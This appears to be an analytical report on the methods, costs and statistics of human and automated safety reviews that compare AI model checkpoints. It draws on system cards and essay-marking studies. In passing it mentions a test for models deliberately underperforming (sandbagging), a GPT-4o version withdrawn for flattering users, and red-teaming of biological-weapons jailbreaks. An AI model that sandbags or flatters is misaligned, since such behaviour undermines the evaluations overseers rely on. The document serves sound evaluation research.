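In the second review, doctoral students and people with doctorates tried to get the models to help with biological weapons. They judged GPT-5 safer 60.0% of the time, with an interval of 53.2% to 66.9%, whose width implies only about 200 comparisons. A minority of the testing used earlier checkpoints of GPT-5, so the win rate isn't based entirely on the released model.

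OpenAI also ran a rubric review on the same subject. Each red teamer worked with either GPT-5 or o3 and tried to get the highest possible score on ten rubrics about biological weapons. The two models' scores had similar distributions, though o3's were often slightly higher. OpenAI rightly considers this consistent with the 60% win rate, since a small difference between models can produce a rate of that size.

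Comparing the rubric review with the pairwise review doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because the reviews differed in other ways. The pairwise review gave each prompt to both models, while in the rubric review a model could score lower because less skilled people attacked it. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether people or an automated grader filled in the rubrics.

### What developers report about their raters

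| Review | Raters | Models' names hidden | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, pairwise | Three groups, sizes not given | Yes | Not given, but a win rate for each group |
| GPT-5, violent attacks, pairwise | 25 security specialists | Yes | Not given |
| GPT-5, biological weapons, pairwise | People with or studying for doctorates, number not given | Probably, since the design was similar | Not given |
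| GPT-5 update, desirable or undesirable | Psychiatrists and psychologists, number not given | Not given | 71% to 77% |

Meta reported more detail for Llama 2 in 2023, including the number of raters per response, the rule for combining their labels and a chance-corrected agreement coefficient. The lack of agreement figures also matters for the pairwise reviews, because a 65% win rate could mean that every expert preferred GPT-5 on about the same two-thirds of prompts, or that each one was almost guessing. In the first case, a developer could identify the prompts on which the model needs work.

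Recent system cards mostly compare model versions by rates, which show more than a single overall win rate would. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance.

### People checking the automated graders

For its main tests of disallowed content, OpenAI uses a language model to decide whether each answer breaks its policies. These system cards mostly mention human reviewers as a check on such graders, and they describe the checks only briefly. To measure factual errors in GPT-5's answers, OpenAI used an automated grader that picked out the claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. People independently judged the same claims and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader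 tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had.

That inspection of the disagreements is a reason to trust the grader, but the 75% agreement rate isn't. If the grader had marked 20% of claims as wrong and people had marked 10%, they would have agreed on 74% by chance. People also judged only the claims that the grader had picked out, so the check couldn't reveal errors in claims the grader had skipped. Inspecting the disagreements also couldn't reveal errors that both the grader and the people had missed.

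Other checks involved even less human judgement. OpenAI validated the grader for long questions about biological threats against a single trusted expert. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the grader's ratings on a stereotyping test as consistent with human ratings but gives no figure for the agreement.

People also review a model's answers when a score looks bad. When OpenAI released GPT-5, one score for sexual content fell significantly. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and judged the violations to be of low severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the score for hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI investigated and traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text, which don't break its policies.

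Both explanations may be right, but investigating only drops in score is risky, because the developer will find the grader's mistakes that make a new model look worse and miss the ones that make it look better. Having people read a random sample of passes and fails from both models would avoid this bias.

When people review only the transcripts that an automated grader flags, they can find false alarms but not cases the grader missed. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a test for deliberate underperformance in which another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts and a researcher looked at those with suspicious scores. Adding more automated graders may not help much. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* warns that the evaluators of that model came largely from one model family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

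### Why results from different releases can't be lined up

A developer with several years of reviews might want to plot the violation rate of every release on one graph. That would usually be a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Two cards published seven weeks apart show how large the effect can be. They report these scores, in percent, on *HealthBench*:

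| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 card | 63.3 | 62.6 | |
| April 2026 card | 60.7 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| April 2026 card, adjusted for length | 56.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 |

In OpenAI's April card, GPT-5.5 scores almost 3 points higher than GPT-5.4, but 4 points lower than GPT-5.4 scored in March. OpenAI had changed how it ran the benchmark and scored the older models again, so the comparison within the April card is the fair one. A new adjustment that lowers the scores of long answers also changed the ranking, moving GPT-5.1 from first of five models to last. A human panel that receives a new instruction about long answers could change its ranking in the same way.

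A change of raters is harder to notice than a new rule because the rubric looks the same, but it can shift the scores a lot, as the differences between the psychiatrists showed. A developer can measure the effect by keeping some old responses and having the new panel rate them. Suppose last year's panel found violations in 20% of the old checkpoint's responses, while this year's panel finds them in 18% of the new checkpoint's responses and 30% of the old ones. The new panel is stricter, and by its standard the violation rate fell by 12 percentage points, whereas comparing last year's 20% with this year's 18% would show a fall of only 2.

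A new checkpoint can look safer than it is if its test prompts are easier than those used for the previous version, and less safe if they are harder. Developers often make tests harder by replacing those that their models have nearly mastered. OpenAI did this before GPT-5.4 with its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

Harder tests can still favour the new model if the developer builds them from the old model's failures. Suppose two checkpoints each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, 50 of them the same. If the developer keeps only the 100 prompts that the old checkpoint failed, its violation rate is 100% and the new one's is 50%, although they are equally safe. Generating fresh answers from the old checkpoint would reduce the bias but not remove it, because the test would still include every prompt that checkpoint always fails.

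Testing on prompts chosen because earlier models failed them probably inflates some of OpenAI's published improvements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the mental health tests as built around cases existing models handled poorly, and the August GPT-5 passed only 27% of the psychosis and mania test. The jailbreak prompts for Astra came from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says the older models' lower refusal rates are expected. The clinicians' conversations may have had the same problem, since OpenAI selected them as likely to produce undesired responses but doesn't say from which model. To avoid this, a developer could choose prompts before seeing any answers, or take equal numbers from each checkpoint's failures.

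Scoring the old checkpoint again is the best protection against all of these changes, and developers sometimes do it. OpenAI ran its new mental health tests on both the August and October versions of GPT-5. Anthropic reported results for both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 when it introduced a new test about elections. Pairwise comparison always provides this protection because raters see the old model's responses each time.

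However, comparisons made at different times are consistent only if the old model stays the same. OpenAI's system cards compare new releases with the latest versions of older models, which may differ from the versions it first launched. GPT-4o changed during 2025, and OpenAI withdrew one version because it flattered users too much, so "better than GPT-4o" could mean different things in January and October. The new model can also change between testing and release. Red teamers tested a nearly finished checkpoint of o3-mini, and OpenAI judged that the results still held for the released version.

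A developer that wants to compare releases over several years therefore needs to keep each model's responses and a checkpoint that still runs. It can measure the effect of new raters or a new rubric by having the saved responses rated again, but it needs the old checkpoint to get responses to new prompts.

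## What each method costs for a given precision

The cost of a review depends on the work of writing the rubric, training the raters and settling disputes, and on the number of judgements and the minutes each one takes. Writing a rubric costs the same whether raters judge 200 responses or 20,000. The cost of training grows with the size of the panel, and a 90-minute session for 20 raters uses 30 paid hours. Settling disputes is easy to leave out of a budget, but it takes 57 hours if 10% of 2,280 responses go to three people who each spend five minutes per response.

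Pairwise comparison may need less writing and training than rubric scoring, because raters can start from a short definition of harm. Nobody seems to have measured that saving in a safety review, and a vague definition could mean more time spent on disputes later. Most available measurements are of minutes per judgement.

### Minutes per judgement

No published safety study appears to have timed people using both methods, so the best timings come from essay marking. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) timed 15 experienced examiners on English essays by 16-year-olds. For comparison, they estimated the time for full marking from real exam records.

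| Task | Average minutes |
|---|---|
| Choose the better of two essays | 3.65 |
| Give one essay a level on each of two criteria | 3.13 |
| Mark one essay in full, with a detailed mark scheme | 8.92 |
| Rank ten essays | 30.58 |

Of these methods, assigning levels is the closest to rubric scoring. Assigning levels to two essays took 6.3 minutes, while comparing two essays took 3.65. Full marking of two essays took almost 18 minutes, so the amount of detail in the rubric affected the time more than the choice between levels and comparison did. The examiners were also told they could rely on a gut reaction when comparing essays, which safety raters can't do when looking for one harmful sentence.

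In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report for England's exams regulator, Holmes, Black and Morin asked examiners to read history essays carefully and avoid snap judgements. Each comparison took about five minutes.

Comparing two responses takes less deliberation than scoring one, but the rater has to read both. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that people judging document relevance chose between two documents slightly faster than they graded one, but took longer when reading time was included. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time between the two methods, with judgements averaging about 10 seconds.

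The savings were larger for material that people can take in at a glance. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing two abstract paintings took 14 seconds and rating one took 25. For representational paintings, the times were 8 and 29 seconds, though only five people's results counted. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which tested computer-generated gestures, found that people finished each page about 6 seconds faster when comparing gestures than when rating them.

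Comparison should save a smaller share of reviewers' time when responses are long, because reviewers have to read both responses under either method. Suppose that, after reading, a reviewer takes one minute to score a response or half a minute to choose between two. If each response takes two minutes to read, comparison cuts the time for a pair from 6 minutes to 4.5, or by 25%. If each takes six minutes to read, it cuts the time from 14 minutes to 12.5, or by 11%.

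Faster judgements don't necessarily save time overall, because each choice may give less information than a pair of scores. Walland and Benton checked how well each method's results predicted the students' marks on a similar essay. For 1,000 essays, assigning three sets of levels to each took 157 hours and gave a correlation of 0.71. Comparison needed ten judgements per essay and 304 hours to reach the same correlation. However, the examiners judged different essays under each method, and the methods didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted those marks.

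Holmes and colleagues got a result more favourable to pairwise comparison. About 4.2 comparisons per essay predicted marks on another part of the qualification as well as one marker did, and 5.0 comparisons predicted them as well as two markers did. Five comparisons take 12.5 minutes per essay if half of each comparison's time is counted towards each of the two essays compared, while two markers take up to 30 minutes.

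But Holmes and colleagues never timed the marking. They assumed that it took about as long as a ranking task, for which examiners' estimates ran from 4 to 40 hours. If marking took six minutes, two markers would need 12 minutes and comparison would save no time. The statistical model was also close to failing at 4.2 comparisons per essay, so a real review would need more than that.

Benton and Gallacher offer an explanation for such results in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* They analysed essays that examiners had both compared and marked several times, and found that the number of judgements could explain any advantage of comparison. Marking also improved when several people marked each essay. A fair test should therefore give both methods the same number of paid hours.

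### How many judgements two checkpoints need

Ranking individual essays requires a good estimate for each one, but a developer comparing two checkpoints only needs a good estimate of the overall difference between them. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the review's power) and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists.

For a win rate p, the number of untied comparisons is

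n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 780 untied comparisons. If raters call ties on 30% of pairs, the developer needs about 1,100 pairs in total.

For violation rates p₁ and p₂, the number of responses from each checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 4% from 2% takes about 1,140 responses per checkpoint, or 2,280 in all.

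The two tests measure different things, so these figures don't show that pairwise comparison is cheaper. A checkpoint could win 55% of comparisons by writing kinder refusals and still have the same violation rate as before.

A fair cost comparison requires both methods to detect the same change. Suppose the violation rate falls from 4% in the older checkpoint to 2% in the newer one, their violations are statistically independent, and raters recognize every violation. About 5.8% of pairs then contain exactly one violation, and the newer checkpoint wins 67% of those. If raters call the remaining pairs ties, the developer needs about 1,100 pairs to get the 65 untied ones that are enough to detect the change. If raters can't call ties and pick at random when they see no difference in safety, the newer checkpoint wins only 51% of all pairs, and detecting that takes about 19,600 pairs.

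With the essay examiners' times for levels and comparisons, the budgets are:

| What the review detects | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of 55%, untied pairs only | 780 comparisons | 47 |
| Fall in violations from 4% to 2%, by rubric | 2,280 scorings | 119 |
| The same fall, by comparison with ties | 1,100 comparisons | 67 |
| The same fall, by forced choice | 19,600 comparisons | 1,190 |

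The 67-hour figure is optimistic because it assumes that raters who compare quickly catch every violation and never prefer one safe response to another. Still, the table suggests that looking for rare violations with a forced choice takes a great deal of rater time.

A rubric review can save work by testing both checkpoints on the same prompts and analysing the results in pairs. McNemar's test does this by counting only the prompts that one checkpoint fails and the other passes. If half of the newer checkpoint's violations occur on prompts that the older one also fails, the review needs about 780 prompts instead of 1,140.

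All of these calculations assume that judgements are independent. If each rater makes m judgements, and two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, then n judgements are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With ten raters and a correlation of 0.02 between comparisons by the same rater, 780 comparisons are only as precise as about 310 independent ones. Even an unlimited number from those ten raters would never be as precise as more than 500, because the developer would mostly be learning about the raters' habits. If 78 raters make ten comparisons each, the same 780 are as precise as about 660 independent ones. More raters require more training, but extra work from a small panel can't replace them. Prompts can cause the same problem if many are variations on one template.

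### Ten checkpoints

Adding checkpoints increases the cost of some designs much faster than others. For ten responses to one prompt, the examiners' times give:

| Design | Judgements per prompt | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score every response | 10 | 31 |
| Compare every pair | 45 | 164 |
| Compare nine responses with the tenth | 9 | 33 |
| Rank all ten together | 1 | 31 |

An eleventh checkpoint would add one rubric scoring, ten comparisons if raters judge every pair, or one comparison if they judge each checkpoint against the fixed reference. A developer who wants every pair judged can spread the 45 pairs among the first ten checkpoints over different prompts, so that no single prompt needs all 45 comparisons.

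One ranking of ten responses implies the results of all 45 comparisons between them, but those results aren't independent. If a rater misreads one response and puts it last, nine implied comparisons may be wrong. In Walland and Benton's study, rankings also predicted students' other marks less well than levels or comparisons did, with a correlation of at most 0.64. The sample may partly explain this, because ordinary marking also predicted those marks slightly less well for those essays.

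Adaptive pairing reduces the number of comparisons by using the results so far to choose the next pair. The software usually picks two items that seem close, because people's choice between a very good item and a very bad one is predictable. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) gives the number of comparisons as N(N − 1)/2 for every pair of N items and on the order of N log N for a dynamic design. With base-2 logarithms, that is roughly 660 instead of 4,950 for 100 items, but 33 instead of 45 for ten. A developer with ten checkpoints would therefore gain much less than an exam board with thousands of essays.

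Adaptive pairing can also make results look more reliable than they are. Holmes and colleagues cite work by Bramley and Vitello, who had separate groups of examiners judge the same 150 essays with adaptive pairs and with random pairs. That work suggests adaptive pairing inflates scale separation reliability, the usual statistic. It is the share of variance in the estimated strengths that isn't measurement error.

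The likely reason is that the software pairs an essay that wins its first comparisons by luck with other apparently strong essays, and makes few comparisons that test whether it belongs among them. The estimates then spread out too far, and the extra spread raises the reliability statistic as if it reflected real differences in quality. Holmes and colleagues mention a study of geography essays that used adaptive pairing and reported very high reliability, although its results correlated at only 0.63 with ordinary marks. Unreliable marks could also have lowered that correlation.

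A developer who uses adaptive pairing can check its reliability by running it separately with two groups of raters and correlating the two sets of strength estimates, because chance results in one group's early comparisons won't carry over to the other's.

### More responses or more raters

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters needed for a reliable score on a single response. For the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, whose pooled ICC was 0.269 for one rater, a reliability of 0.80 requires

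k = 0.80 × (1 − 0.269) / [0.269 × (1 − 0.80)] = 10.9

or 11 raters. Six would reach 0.67, and 25 would reach 0.90. For the scale on boundaries, where the ICC was 0.087, even 0.80 would take 42 psychiatrists.

A panel of 42 psychiatrists would produce a stable mean, but it wouldn't settle what the standard should be. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a response a 2 because it has no disclaimer, and the other half would give it a 4. The mean of a large panel will be close to 3, which reflects the mix of opinions in the profession. A developer who recruits from a clinic where four in five psychiatrists insist on disclaimers will get an equally stable 2.4. Somebody still has to decide whether a disclaimer is compulsory, and that can be done in a meeting without paying 42 psychiatrists.

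Comparing checkpoints rarely requires a reliable score for every response. A developer who can collect 1,100 scores could have one rater score each of 1,100 responses, or 11 raters score each of 100 responses. If the ICC is 0.269 and the raters' errors are independent, the variance of the checkpoint's mean score is about 3.7 times as large under the second plan, because 100 responses represent the checkpoint less well.

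*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings. It tested how often a repeated study would rank the same systems in the same order. With a fixed budget, one rating for each of n documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of n/2 documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that supports the same conclusion for comparisons with two outcomes, provided the budget is large enough and certain assumptions hold.

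The best plan is different for rare violations, because raters can spend extra labels where they matter. Suppose each rater is right 95% of the time, whether the response is safe or a violation, and makes errors independently of the others. To detect a fall from 4% to 2%, the developer would need:

| Plan | Responses per checkpoint | Labels per checkpoint | Measured violation rates |
|---|---|---|---|
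| One label each | 3,440 | 3,440 | 8.6% and 6.8% |
| Three labels each, majority decides | 1,430 | 4,290 | 4.7% and 2.7% |
| One label, and two more if the first is a fail | 1,410 | about 1,630 | 4.3% and 2.4% |

Labeling every response three times costs more than labeling a larger sample once. Rechecking only the responses that failed costs less than half as much as either, and brings the measured rates close to the true ones. The raters who recheck shouldn't know that a response has already failed, so the developer should mix in some that passed. Rechecking the fails can't recover violations that the first rater missed, so if misses are more common than false alarms, the developer will have to check some of the passes too.

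A developer who wants to know how opinion is divided needs many more raters per response. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used the DICES safety ratings and a set of toxicity ratings to find the best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item when testing for differences between models. When its simulations accounted for each rater's behavior across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES on one measure of error, and from 9 to 20 for toxicity. The total budget needed for a significant result also rose.

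These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one set of labels can cover both many raters and many responses. A developer comparing checkpoints on average harm can recruit a large panel and give each member different prompts.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items that are likely to divide opinion. That would be efficient if a developer could identify those items in advance, but the study's predictions correlated only moderately with the observed disagreement and often underestimated it on the items with the most sharply opposed ratings. It seems safer to collect two labels per item first and add raters where they differ.

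### Combining rubrics and comparisons

A release decision usually depends on whether the model meets an absolute limit, and checking that requires a rubric. If raters find no violations in 300 randomly chosen responses, the developer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%, assuming the raters miss nothing.

Comparison is more useful for changes that the rubric's levels don't capture, such as slightly less detail about finding an address. A developer could score 1,140 responses from each checkpoint and have other raters compare 780 of the pairs, which would take about 166 hours at the examiners' speeds, or more if there are ties. Asking the same rater to score two responses and then choose between them would save most of the extra reading, but the choice would probably repeat the scores and so add little new evidence.

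Reviewers can also score every item and then compare only those with close scores. *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023) used this method on skin sensations. Participants rated each sensation and then compared only those with ratings less than two points apart. The comparisons separated some sensations that had received the same rating, and the study concludes that the combination saves time.

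This works less well with a pass-or-fail safety label. In the earlier example with violation rates of 4% and 2%, both responses have the same label in 94% of pairs, so nearly all pairs would go on to the comparison stage. A developer could compare a random sample of those pairs or use a severity scale with more levels.

Repeating anchor items across reviews makes either method more useful over time. If changes in an anchor's score between reviews have a standard deviation of one point, 100 anchors would give a review an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.3 points in a panel's strictness. In a review of 2,280 responses, those anchors add about 4% to the number of responses to score.

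A safety team needs clear anchors for training raters and borderline ones for measuring drift. Holmes and colleagues used clear examples of different levels of quality to teach examiners the scale, and advise against anchors that are hard to evaluate. Their comparison task ranked the anchors in the same order as senior examiners had. But clear anchors wouldn't reveal that a panel had become slightly stricter, because strict and lenient raters would both pass a plain refusal.

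### When specialists write and graders score

Developers can reduce the cost per response much further by having specialists write or check a rubric that an automated grader applies. Three projects from 2026 divided the work differently, and each had people check the result.

Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026), in *HelpBench*, put the most specialist work into the rubrics. They collected 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, such as whether an abuser could track someone through a device. Six researchers wrote the rubrics, one for each question. One researcher drafted each rubric, sometimes starting from a model's version, and another expert in the topic checked it, often after more research and extensive changes. The grader then scored 40,500 responses, which would have taken people more than 2,000 hours at three minutes per response.

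For the human check, an expert scored one response to each question and a second expert reviewed the scores. The grader's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.85 overall, 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on criteria about tone and delivery. This is good evidence that the grader can recognize specific facts. It is weaker evidence of how well it would score new responses, because Meiklejohn and colleagues refined the grader's instructions until the correlation stopped improving and don't report a separate test set. A correlation also wouldn't reveal whether the grader gave every response ten points too many. Because the two experts resolved their disagreements, the check doesn't show how closely experts agree when they score alone.

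The total score can also hide a serious mistake. In a sample *HelpBench* rubric about anonymous browsing software, the factual criteria are worth 21 points. A response that makes the more serious of the two listed false claims but gets everything else right still earns 16 of those points, or 76%.

For *RubRIX*, Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on 29 yes-or-no questions about advice to people caring for relatives with dementia. Three of the researchers reviewed 150 of the grader's evaluations and, after settling their differences, considered 133 (89%) appropriate. Two outside researchers agreed with the grader in 88% of cases, and two clinicians on the project agreed with it in about 95%.

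These reviewers judged whether the grader's verdict was appropriate, which is easier than finding the risks themselves. The grader found on average only one to four of the 29 risks in each original response, so a reviewer who skimmed would mostly be approving correct "no" answers and could easily overlook a missed risk. A reviewer's single judgment of the whole evaluation also doesn't show which of the 29 questions the grader handles badly.

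Goel and colleagues then had models revise their answers using the grader's feedback, and the grader's risk scores fell by as much as 98%. Clinicians who read 50 pairs of original and revised answers found modest but consistent improvement in empathy and tone, but also some inaccuracies that the revisions had kept or introduced. The same grader supplied the feedback and scored the revisions, so its scores probably overstated the improvement.

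In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the rubrics for DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 prompts. Safety specialists first revised the definitions of 84 kinds of harm that the model used. They then reviewed 252 of the finished rubrics and found 251 reasonable. These rubrics look much better than the model-written ones in *RubricBench*, perhaps because the specialists had revised the definitions. But a specialist reviewing a finished rubric can easily approve a sensible list without noticing that it omits a harm.

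With these rubrics, the best automated grader agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 236 responses, compared with 87.3% when it had only a general safety instruction. Two other graders with the same rubrics agreed on 89% and 90%, so the result depends on the grader as well as the rubric. Li and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.864, but this is between two automated graders. Their main results don't include agreement between the people who labelled the responses, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 5% disagreement comes from human labelling errors.

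A 5% error rate may be acceptable for models with high violation rates. But the safest model's violation rate on the benchmark's easier prompts was only about 2%, so the grader's errors could outnumber the violations.

People therefore still have to read many responses when violations are rare. If they read 300 responses that a grader passed and find no violations, up to 1% of all the responses it passed could still contain violations, at 95% confidence. A grader that reports a 2% violation rate could then be missing half as many violations as it reports. Lowering the limit to 0.2% would require reading about 1,500 passed responses with no violations, more than the 1,140 responses per checkpoint in the original rubric review.
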